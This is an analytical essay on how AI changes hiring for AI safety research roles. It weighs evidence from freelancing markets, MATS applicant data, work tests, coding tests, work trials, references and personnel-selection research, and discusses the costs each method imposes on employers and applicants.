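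A better interview thus helps recruiters and gives applicants more reason to learn. But it has no effect if recruiters would rather hire someone who has many papers but little understanding than reject them. They then hire people who fail the interview, and nobody has a reason to study deeply. A better interview also doesn't help if recruiters expect everyone to study shallowly, because they then assume that anyone who passes was lucky and reject everybody, even a lone applicant who studied deeply. Recruiters can get stuck this way however much they care about understanding, and Pal and Park think that departments would have to commit together, in advance, to rewarding it.

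In one of the five patterns, recruiters hire only people with few papers, because they take many papers as a sign of AI use. High-potential applicants can't get hired even if they study deeply, because the model assumes they always write many papers. In practice, a prolific researcher could leave most of their papers off their CV, so this pattern would probably break down.

Pal and Park also consider AI that lets high-potential applicants write twice as many papers as anyone else. Recruiters then hire these applicants for their papers alone once 2*A* reaches *r*, so high-potential applicants stop studying deeply at half the previous value of *A*. In simulations where applicants and recruiters copied whoever was doing best, they often settled into a state where nobody studied deeply, especially when the interview was inaccurate.

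Pal and Park test the model only in simulations and don't discuss AI safety, so applying it to the field is an inference. It seems to fit the early stages of hiring, when an employer has only a CV and perhaps a short interview. It fits less well once a trusted colleague has worked with the applicant, since that colleague's opinion is like a very accurate interview. Papers may also be worth less to an AI safety organisation than to a university, because the organisation gains little by hiring someone for output it could get by running the same agent itself.

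The model's most doubtful assumption is that people learn nothing about their field while using AI. Pal and Park acknowledge that they left out such learning, and they cite a study of competitive programmers in which AI-style practice was associated with weaker skill growth in some groups and stronger performance in others.

### What happened when AI started writing job applications

Nobody has measured how AI has changed the value of a research project to AI safety employers. The closest field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid on them with a price and a short written proposal.

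Before language models became common, employers rewarded freelancers who tailored their proposals to the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on a freelancing site, using a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job post. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because they took more effort and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

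After language models spread, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, people tended to have spent less time on the more tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before AI and removed the written proposals to estimate how hiring would change if proposals became useless. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing overall, because they paid lower wages to the less able people they hired. AI safety employers rarely choose the cheapest applicant, so lower wages would not make up for weaker hires in the same way.

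In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications on Freelancer.com, which introduced an AI writing tool in April 2023 for people on certain membership plans. After that, the correlation between how well a proposal was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. People who tailored their own proposals therefore gained less from the effort because others were using AI.

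Employers turned to freelancers' past record instead, and the correlation between replies and the site's reputation score rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Relying on past record may not have helped employers much either, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that a freelancer's visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had revealed.

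Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall number of hires or in wages, though they call this result preliminary. Employers had plenty of applicants and kept hiring, but they relied on different evidence.

A research project takes months, whereas a proposal for a small coding job takes minutes, so the effect on projects may be much smaller. If AI safety employers do respond in the same way, they will rely even more on people they know and on colleagues' opinions. A reference from someone who has supervised a candidate's research is probably much better evidence than a star rating. But newcomers without contacts, whom public projects were supposed to help enter the field, would lose out.

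### AI-written text in MATS applications

In AI safety, MATS ran its summer 2026 applicants' answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) had at least one answer that Pangram judged very likely to be AI-generated. The share was about half for some technical governance questions but only 7% to 12% for writing samples, the part of the application closest to research output.

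Most applicants answered a reasoning question. Mentors went on to rank 9.7% of the 1,546 applicants whose answer looked human, compared with 5.1% of the 430 whose answer looked AI-generated. With groups of this size, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In its overview, MATS describes this gap as an implicit penalty for using AI and recommends an explicit policy, which it expects to discourage AI use and be fairer. But in its detailed analysis, MATS acknowledges that it can't separate a penalty for using AI from lower scores for weak content. Mentors' dislike of AI prose probably explains only a small part of the gap, since most of it arose before mentors saw the applications, when language models were screening and scoring them. Applicants who let an AI write their answers may also have been less interested in MATS from the start.

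MATS notes that Pangram can also wrongly flag people who used AI only to edit their own writing, particularly those whose first language isn't English. They might lose a place because they used AI to correct their grammar. It's safer for applicants to write important passages without AI, even where the rules allow it, because they can't know who or what will read them.

### Less work for junior researchers?

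AI may also reduce the value of the skills a project demonstrates. The hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Some teams at the big AI companies said their way of working had already "completely changed" in three years. They expected more demand for people with research taste and strategic judgment, and for people who could coordinate AI systems.

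In their experience, senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. Senior engineers notice when the AI has designed a program badly and correct it, while juniors often accept the design and someone else has to rewrite it later. If so, AI makes the shortage of supervisors worse, because a junior who produces four times as much code with AI gives a senior colleague four times as much to check.

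Teichman, who conducted the interviews, told a reader that the companies still wanted Iterators but expected AI to take over most of an Iterator's skills within a few years, and were looking for ones with exceptional research taste. The companies are not yet sure how their own teams will change, and it is too early to check their forecast. A year later, METR investigated Anthropic and found that researchers were doing more with AI's help and still directing the work. This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't show that companies are hiring fewer juniors.

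A well-executed but routine project now helps an applicant less, because it is weaker evidence that they can run experiments and because employers expect to need that ability less. Employers want evidence of research taste instead, which has always been hard to see in a paper.

### Directing AI as a skill

AI-assisted output may also be evidence of the skill employers want. If a job consists of getting good research out of AI systems, someone who has done so has shown that they can do the job, and marking them down for it makes no more sense than marking down an engineer for using a compiler. Google DeepMind's engineering interviews, which allow coding agents, already reward this skill.

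Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, that AI will greatly amplify what researchers can do. He advises them to build skills that complement it, along with agency, taste and judgment. He is also one of the researchers behind the test of agents on unpublished papers, which partly supports his view. The agents failed at choosing what to pursue and knowing when to start again. Someone who noticed after five hours that the agent had stopped exploring, and told it to keep exploring, might have ended up with a much better paper.

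There is also a little evidence from Freelancer.com. Most people who used the AI tool submitted its draft almost unchanged. Cui and colleagues found that when the same freelancer spent one standard deviation longer editing, their chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Freelancers may have edited more carefully when they were better suited to a job, so the editing may not have caused all of the increase.

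A reader can't easily tell from a finished paper how the applicant directed the AI agent. Two applicants might publish equally good papers, one after rejecting six of the agent's proposals and the other after accepting the first. An applicant could show this by publishing a record of the main decisions, including what the agent suggested and why they overruled it. An AI could also write a convincing record, but the applicant would have to defend it in an interview.

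Whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak applicants probably depends on the project. On Freelancer.com, people who had previously written less tailored proposals gained the most from the AI tool, which needed one click and no judgment. Hiring managers in AI safety think experienced people gain the most from AI, in work that needs judgment throughout. If both are right, AI should close the gap on routine projects, such as extending a known method to a new case, and leave it open or widen it on ill-defined questions. Routine projects used to be the safer choice for someone who needed a job, but they may lose that advantage as employers learn how little of the work an applicant now has to do.

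## What other evidence can employers use, and what does it cost them?

An employer who learns less from a finished project can set applicants a task, interview them, work with them for a while, or ask someone who has worked with them before. All of these take more staff time than reading a CV, so an employer with hundreds of applications has to choose which applicants to assess this way. The methods also favour different people. A parent who could never spend three unpaid months on a project might manage a ten-hour test, while someone with a well-known former supervisor may not need to do the project or the test.

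### Work tests

Work test answers are easier to compare than research projects because every candidate does the same task, and no mentor has chosen the question or fixed the analysis.

Neel Nanda, the MATS mentor who told Hobbhahn that CV screening is noisy, gives his own applicants a ten-hour task. He says the difference between what he learns from the task and from a CV is "like night and day". Because of the task, he accepts people with mediocre CVs and turns down others with impressive ones. He hasn't published how the people he chose this way turned out. But if selecting by task and selecting by CV favor such different people, at least one method must miss a lot of good applicants.

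Applicants put in most of the hours a work test takes. If 100 people do a ten-hour task and a researcher takes half an hour to grade each answer, the applicants spend 1,000 hours and the researcher spends 50. An employer who doesn't pay for the applicants' time has little reason to keep the test short.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the MATS programme's research streams and set a take-home test, which 87 applicants completed in 2026. MATS reports that the test was five hours long and that six of the 87 received offers from that stream. If everyone used the full five hours, applicants spent 435 hours on it, or more than 70 for each offer. Other mentors still ranked 29% of the people whom this stream rejected after the test.

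MATS also tried to test research taste directly that summer by asking applicants to read about an imaginary research direction and evaluate it. Each mentor decided whether to use the test, and about half of the 791 shortlisted applicants on the empirical track took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results for 393 of them.

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor | Average score |
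|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 26 (47%) | 64.4 |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 49 (28%) | 53.2 |
| Near expectations | 91 | 19 (21%) | 45.9 |
| Below expectations | 50 | 6 (12%) | 34.6 |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 3 (12.5%) | 64.2 |

The test score predicted, with an AUC of 0.63, which applicants mentors would rank, where 0.5 is chance. The overall application score did about as well for the same people, at 0.62. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so combining them might improve the prediction. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the first part of the test to the application score raised the AUC by 0.05, but the confidence interval just included zero.

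These figures show whom mentors chose but don't measure how well those people later did. MATS says flagged applicants ranked low because mentors looked past their high scores, so the mentors may have seen the scores. If they did, the test was partly predicting choices that its own scores had influenced.

The applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI scored almost exactly as well as the best honest applicants. Anyone who misused AI without being caught would probably have received the top grade, and nobody knows how many people did this. An employer can allow AI and make the task harder, or have someone watch the applicant work, but watching takes staff time that a take-home test was supposed to save.

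A separate writing test for policy applicants was less informative. According to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, the 16 applicants whom mentors ranked and the 66 whom they didn't rank had the same average score, 3.2. These figures don't support MATS's comment that the ranked applicants scored visibly higher.

### Standard coding tests

An automatically graded coding test costs an employer very little per applicant. MATS used one from the testing company CodeSignal in three cohorts. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

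| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

MATS calls it a paradox that a test that helped people get in did not predict how well they did afterward. MATS recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

The admission figures aren't surprising, since reviewers in those cohorts could use the scores. MATS also recorded a zero for anyone it judged to have cheated. The lack of any link with mentors' ratings is harder to interpret, but it may be due to range restriction, since few people with poor scores became fellows.

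There is some sign of this in the ratings, where fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). We would expect this if MATS admitted some strong coders despite modest commitment and some weaker coders because they were very committed. The mentors also had no separate rating for coding, so a fellow's programming could have saved others a week of work without showing up clearly in the data.

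With about 70 fellows, MATS could also have missed a modest relationship. For cohort 9, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.21 to 0.25. MATS calls the result robust after three cohorts, but it only shows that coding scores are a poor way to choose among people who would get in anyway. Employers may still need to check whether applicants can program.

Another weakness of timed coding puzzles is that people can practise them. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025), a review of research on how software companies hire, reports that some candidates drill puzzles until they pass without having the expertise the job needs, and that the format favours people with time to prepare. Solving a problem in front of an interviewer also makes some candidates anxious enough to do markedly worse.

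Their best-known example is Max Howell, who wrote Homebrew, a free program for installing software that more than 90% of Google's engineers reportedly used. Google turned him down after he failed to invert a binary tree, a standard textbook exercise, on a whiteboard. Howell had about as much public output as any applicant could, but the interview outweighed it. Google may have had other reasons, but it is hard to believe the exercise revealed more about his ability to build useful software than Homebrew did.

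Brown and Vaishampayan suggest take-home tasks and interviews in which candidates use their normal tools, including AI. They acknowledge that few studies have checked whether these alternatives work better in the software industry.

### Evidence from other jobs

Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century, mostly in ordinary jobs. They judge a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. For many years the standard figures came from a summary published in 1998. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated many of these figures and found that most were too high.

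| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Validity exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | Not revised | Not given |
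| Reference check | 0.26 | Not revised | Not given |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job, as in most work tests.

The older figures were too high largely because of how researchers had corrected for range restriction. They measured how much it weakened the correlation in studies of job applicants, then applied that correction to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had hired them by other means, so range restriction had usually weakened the correlation only slightly. For work samples, 53 of the 54 studies tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues adjusted only for errors in the performance ratings, which raised the average correlation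 from 0.26 to 0.33.

Some psychologists object that leaving out the correction makes the new figures too low. The dispute is mainly about cognitive ability tests. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lowered the estimate for those tests again, to 0.23, but kept the figures for structured interviews and work samples.

Suppose an employer hires the top tenth of applicants by one method, and that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Given these correlations, people hired through a structured interview would perform on average 0.74 standard deviations above the typical applicant, compared with 0.58 for a work sample and 0.33 for an unstructured interview. An employer could therefore gain a lot for very little money by writing down the questions in advance, asking everyone the same ones and scoring the answers.

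The validity of structured interviews varies so much between settings that a bad one can do worse than an ordinary work sample. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every combination of five common methods, including each method alone, and got 0.47 using their revised figures and 0.51 using the old ones.

These studies didn't look at AI safety researchers, and they give no figure for a publication record. Supervisors in most jobs can see fairly soon whether someone is doing well, whereas a research manager may wait a year to find out whether a project was worth doing. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level jobs that people learn after they are hired. This matters more for a fellowship that takes beginners than for a safety organisation that wants people who can start work immediately.

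Researchers who interview the same person can also reach different conclusions. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant says that twelve mentors invited them to interview and five accepted them, an unusually high number for that cohort. Some of the other seven may have had no room or wanted someone with a different background, but a person who applied to only one of them could easily have concluded that they weren't good enough for the programme.

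### Work trials

In a work trial, an employer sees how a candidate does the job over days or weeks, including how they ask for help, respond to criticism and recover from a mistake. This behavior is hard to fake under daily supervision, though a candidate can work 70-hour weeks for a month without being able to keep that up for a year.

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 disagreed about how long trials should be. Some thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people. MATS doesn't explain that figure, but it is roughly consistent with the number of trials that fit in a year. A programme that runs three cohorts a year can fill each place three times, while four-week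 trials could fill it 13 times, or 4.3 times as many.

In a four-week trial, a supervisor can see whether someone writes sound code, works quickly and gets on with the team, but probably not whether that person would choose a good question, notice two months later that it was leading nowhere, and find a better one. Short trials might therefore suit a team that needs another experimenter. A team with nobody to supervise a new hire needs to know whether a candidate can work independently, but it is also the team least able to supervise a six-month trial to find out.

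Short trials also produce less research. The organisations that suggested them accepted this, but a candidate might not. Suppose an employer hires one in five of the people it tries out for four weeks. Each hire then takes 20 weeks of candidates' time, and four people resume their job search without a paper. If a senior researcher spends three hours a week with each candidate, each hire also takes 60 hours of that researcher's time. Fellows who aren't hired after three months at least have a project to show other employers.

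Much shorter trials can work for well-defined engineering. For *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), Schons, Bermejo and colleagues looked for people outside the field who could do technical safety work. They approached 97 companies and received 20 applications. In July and August 2025, eight of those companies took part in a three-day trial. They had to program a method for making a model forget selected data in stages, fit it into an existing codebase, send daily updates and write up the result.

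Of the eight companies in the trial, three earned a full recommendation for AI safety work, all with scores above 90%. Two earned a conditional recommendation, with scores between 50% and 70%, and three earned none. So 63% earned at least a conditional recommendation, but with only eight companies, the true rate among similar volunteers could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The 12 other applicants withdrew or were rejected before the trial, so the rate among all companies is probably lower.

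The companies charged between $45 and $350 an hour, although two did the trial for free. At those prices, three eight-hour days from one person would cost $1,080 to $8,400. That is far more than a CV screen costs, but small compared with a year of a senior researcher's time spent on a bad hire. The trial also tested the company's work rather than any one employee's, so a consultancy could put its best engineer on the trial and send someone else to do the job.

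Schons and colleagues also tried to find qualified people from LinkedIn profiles, and their results show that CVs are of little use for screening at that scale. They estimated that about 1,100 of the nearly 3.3 million employees at 403 consultancies had strong machine learning research skills, with a plausible range of about 250 to 3,200. Their screening method was nearly 11 times as likely to select a qualified person as an unqualified one. But because only about one person in 2,900 was qualified, it would still select roughly 270 unqualified people for every qualified one.

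Even the very competent consulting companies preferred to have someone else, such as a senior alignment researcher, set the goals and take responsibility for the research direction. Like many junior researchers, they could carry out a plan but needed someone to supply it, so consultants don't solve the shortage of supervisors.

AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 failed the same trial in 2025, scoring 30% to 40% across 16 runs. Much stronger models have come out since, so an employer using this task today would need to check that the result still reflects the candidate's own ability.

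### References and standard evaluations

A reference is cheap for an employer because somebody else has already done the observing. The difficulty is knowing what the referee's praise means.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in the summer 2026 selection, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Applicants with such a referee had often worked in the field already, so they may have been stronger for reasons unrelated to the reference. Among shortlisted applicants on the empirical track, having such a referee predicted ranking only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.57).

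MATS recorded where each referee worked but did not analyse what the referee wrote, so its figures can't show whether a detailed, candid reference predicts good research. According to MATS, applicants with an academic referee in AI and machine learning were more likely to be ranked in 2026, but in an earlier cohort, mentors gave lower ratings to fellows with such a referee, averaging 7.18 out of 10 compared with 7.67 for the others. Only 40 fellows had such a referee, so the gap may be due to chance, but it doesn't support judging applicants by their referee's job title.

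The standard evaluation proposed after the MATS interviews would give each fellow a structured assessment from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication, independence and other qualities. An employer could then see, for example, that a mentor thought someone worked fast and communicated clearly but needed a lot of direction, which a general letter of praise would probably leave out.

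If jobs depend on these assessments, mentors who want their fellows to do well will be tempted to inflate them. Mentors' ratings at MATS already average more than 7 out of 10, even though the stakes seem to have been much lower than they would be for a public evaluation. An employer could correct for a generous mentor by comparing each score with that mentor's average. An 8 from a mentor who averages 6.5 would then count for more than a 9 from one who averages 8.8.

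That correction would take a while to become useful. MATS had fewer than two fellows per mentor in summer 2025. At that rate, a mentor who took part in every cohort would need about six cohorts, or two years on the current schedule, to rate ten people. It might help sooner to ask mentors for specific examples, such as a time the fellow changed their mind about an experiment without prompting.

A standard evaluation could also harm people who don't have one. Someone who worked alone or narrowly missed a fellowship would have nothing comparable to submit. A fellow might withhold a poor evaluation, and employers would soon suspect that any missing evaluation was poor. One mentor who got on badly with a fellow could then affect that person's applications for years. Letting fellows add a reply, or a second assessment from a research manager, would reduce this risk but take more staff time.

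### Hiring without an advertisement

Some employers rely so heavily on acquaintances that they never advertise jobs. One writer on careers in the field guesses that 30% to 50% of paid roles in AI safety and the wider effective altruism movement bypass open hiring. That guess includes people who raise money for their own projects, so the share of jobs that employers fill privately should be lower.

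A commenter who agreed with the general picture estimated that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public posting, but only around 20% of junior ones. Neither figure comes from hiring records. If the commenter is right, most newcomers can still compete for most of the jobs they could realistically get, but their contacts will matter more as they advance.

Private hiring saves a small organisation a lot of work. Open rounds in the field often involve several interviews, timed tests and sometimes a trial lasting a day or even a week. An employer who knows three good people can skip most of that, and may know more about each of them than any test would show. The drawback is harder to see because the employer never meets the better candidate who didn't know about the job.

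People can also game this system by spending their effort on conferences and shared offices instead of research. The writer who made the estimate advises professionals to do some of this, and to learn the ideas, books and history that people in the field take for granted. That knowledge can be useful in a strategy job, but an employer may mistake familiar vocabulary for good judgment. One hiring manager at a small governance organisation replied that he deliberately also considers people outside the community. He wants people who take the risks seriously and have thought about them, but doesn't much care whether they know the community's terms.

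### Who is shut out?

Public research output is often the fairest option for people without contacts, but only if they can afford to produce it. Someone who needs £2,000 a month to live on would have to save £6,000 before starting a three-month project, or work on it for five hours every weekend for two years. A ten-hour work test is much easier to fit around a job.

Someone who applies to ten employers and takes a ten-hour test for each would spend 100 hours, and the employers might all learn the same thing. The applicant can use a single project in all ten applications and may learn something from doing it. If employers accepted one another's test results, applicants would save most of that time, but a leaked answer would then help a cheater much more.

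| Evidence | Who has most trouble providing it | What an employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public project | People who can't work unpaid, or whose work is confidential | Accept private reports and shorter projects |
| Work test | People with little free time, especially if they apply widely | Pay for the time and keep the test short |
| Timed coding test | People who can't practise, or who freeze under observation | Use realistic tasks and normal tools |
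| Work trial | People who can't leave a job, or whose visa forbids other work | Pay, and offer evenings or part-time hours |
| Reference from the field | People who have never worked with anyone in it | Ask outside referees for specific examples |
| Private hiring | Anyone the employer hasn't met | Advertise the job |

Methods also differ in how they affect racial groups. Sackett and colleagues report that Black people score on average 0.67 standard deviations lower than white people on work samples, but only 0.23 lower in structured interviews. Not all of those figures come from job applicants. If 10% of white applicants reached the pass mark on each method, and scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, about 2.6% of Black applicants would pass the work sample and 6.5% would pass the interview. On these averages, a structured interview predicts performance better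 than a work sample and excludes fewer Black applicants.

Interviewing an applicant takes far more staff time than reading a CV. One organisation in the field had 670 applicants for a single post. Giving each of them a half-hour structured interview would take 335 hours of staff time, or more than eight working weeks, before any second round. Most employers will therefore keep using a quicker method first, and people who can't get past that screen won't benefit from a fairer interview later.
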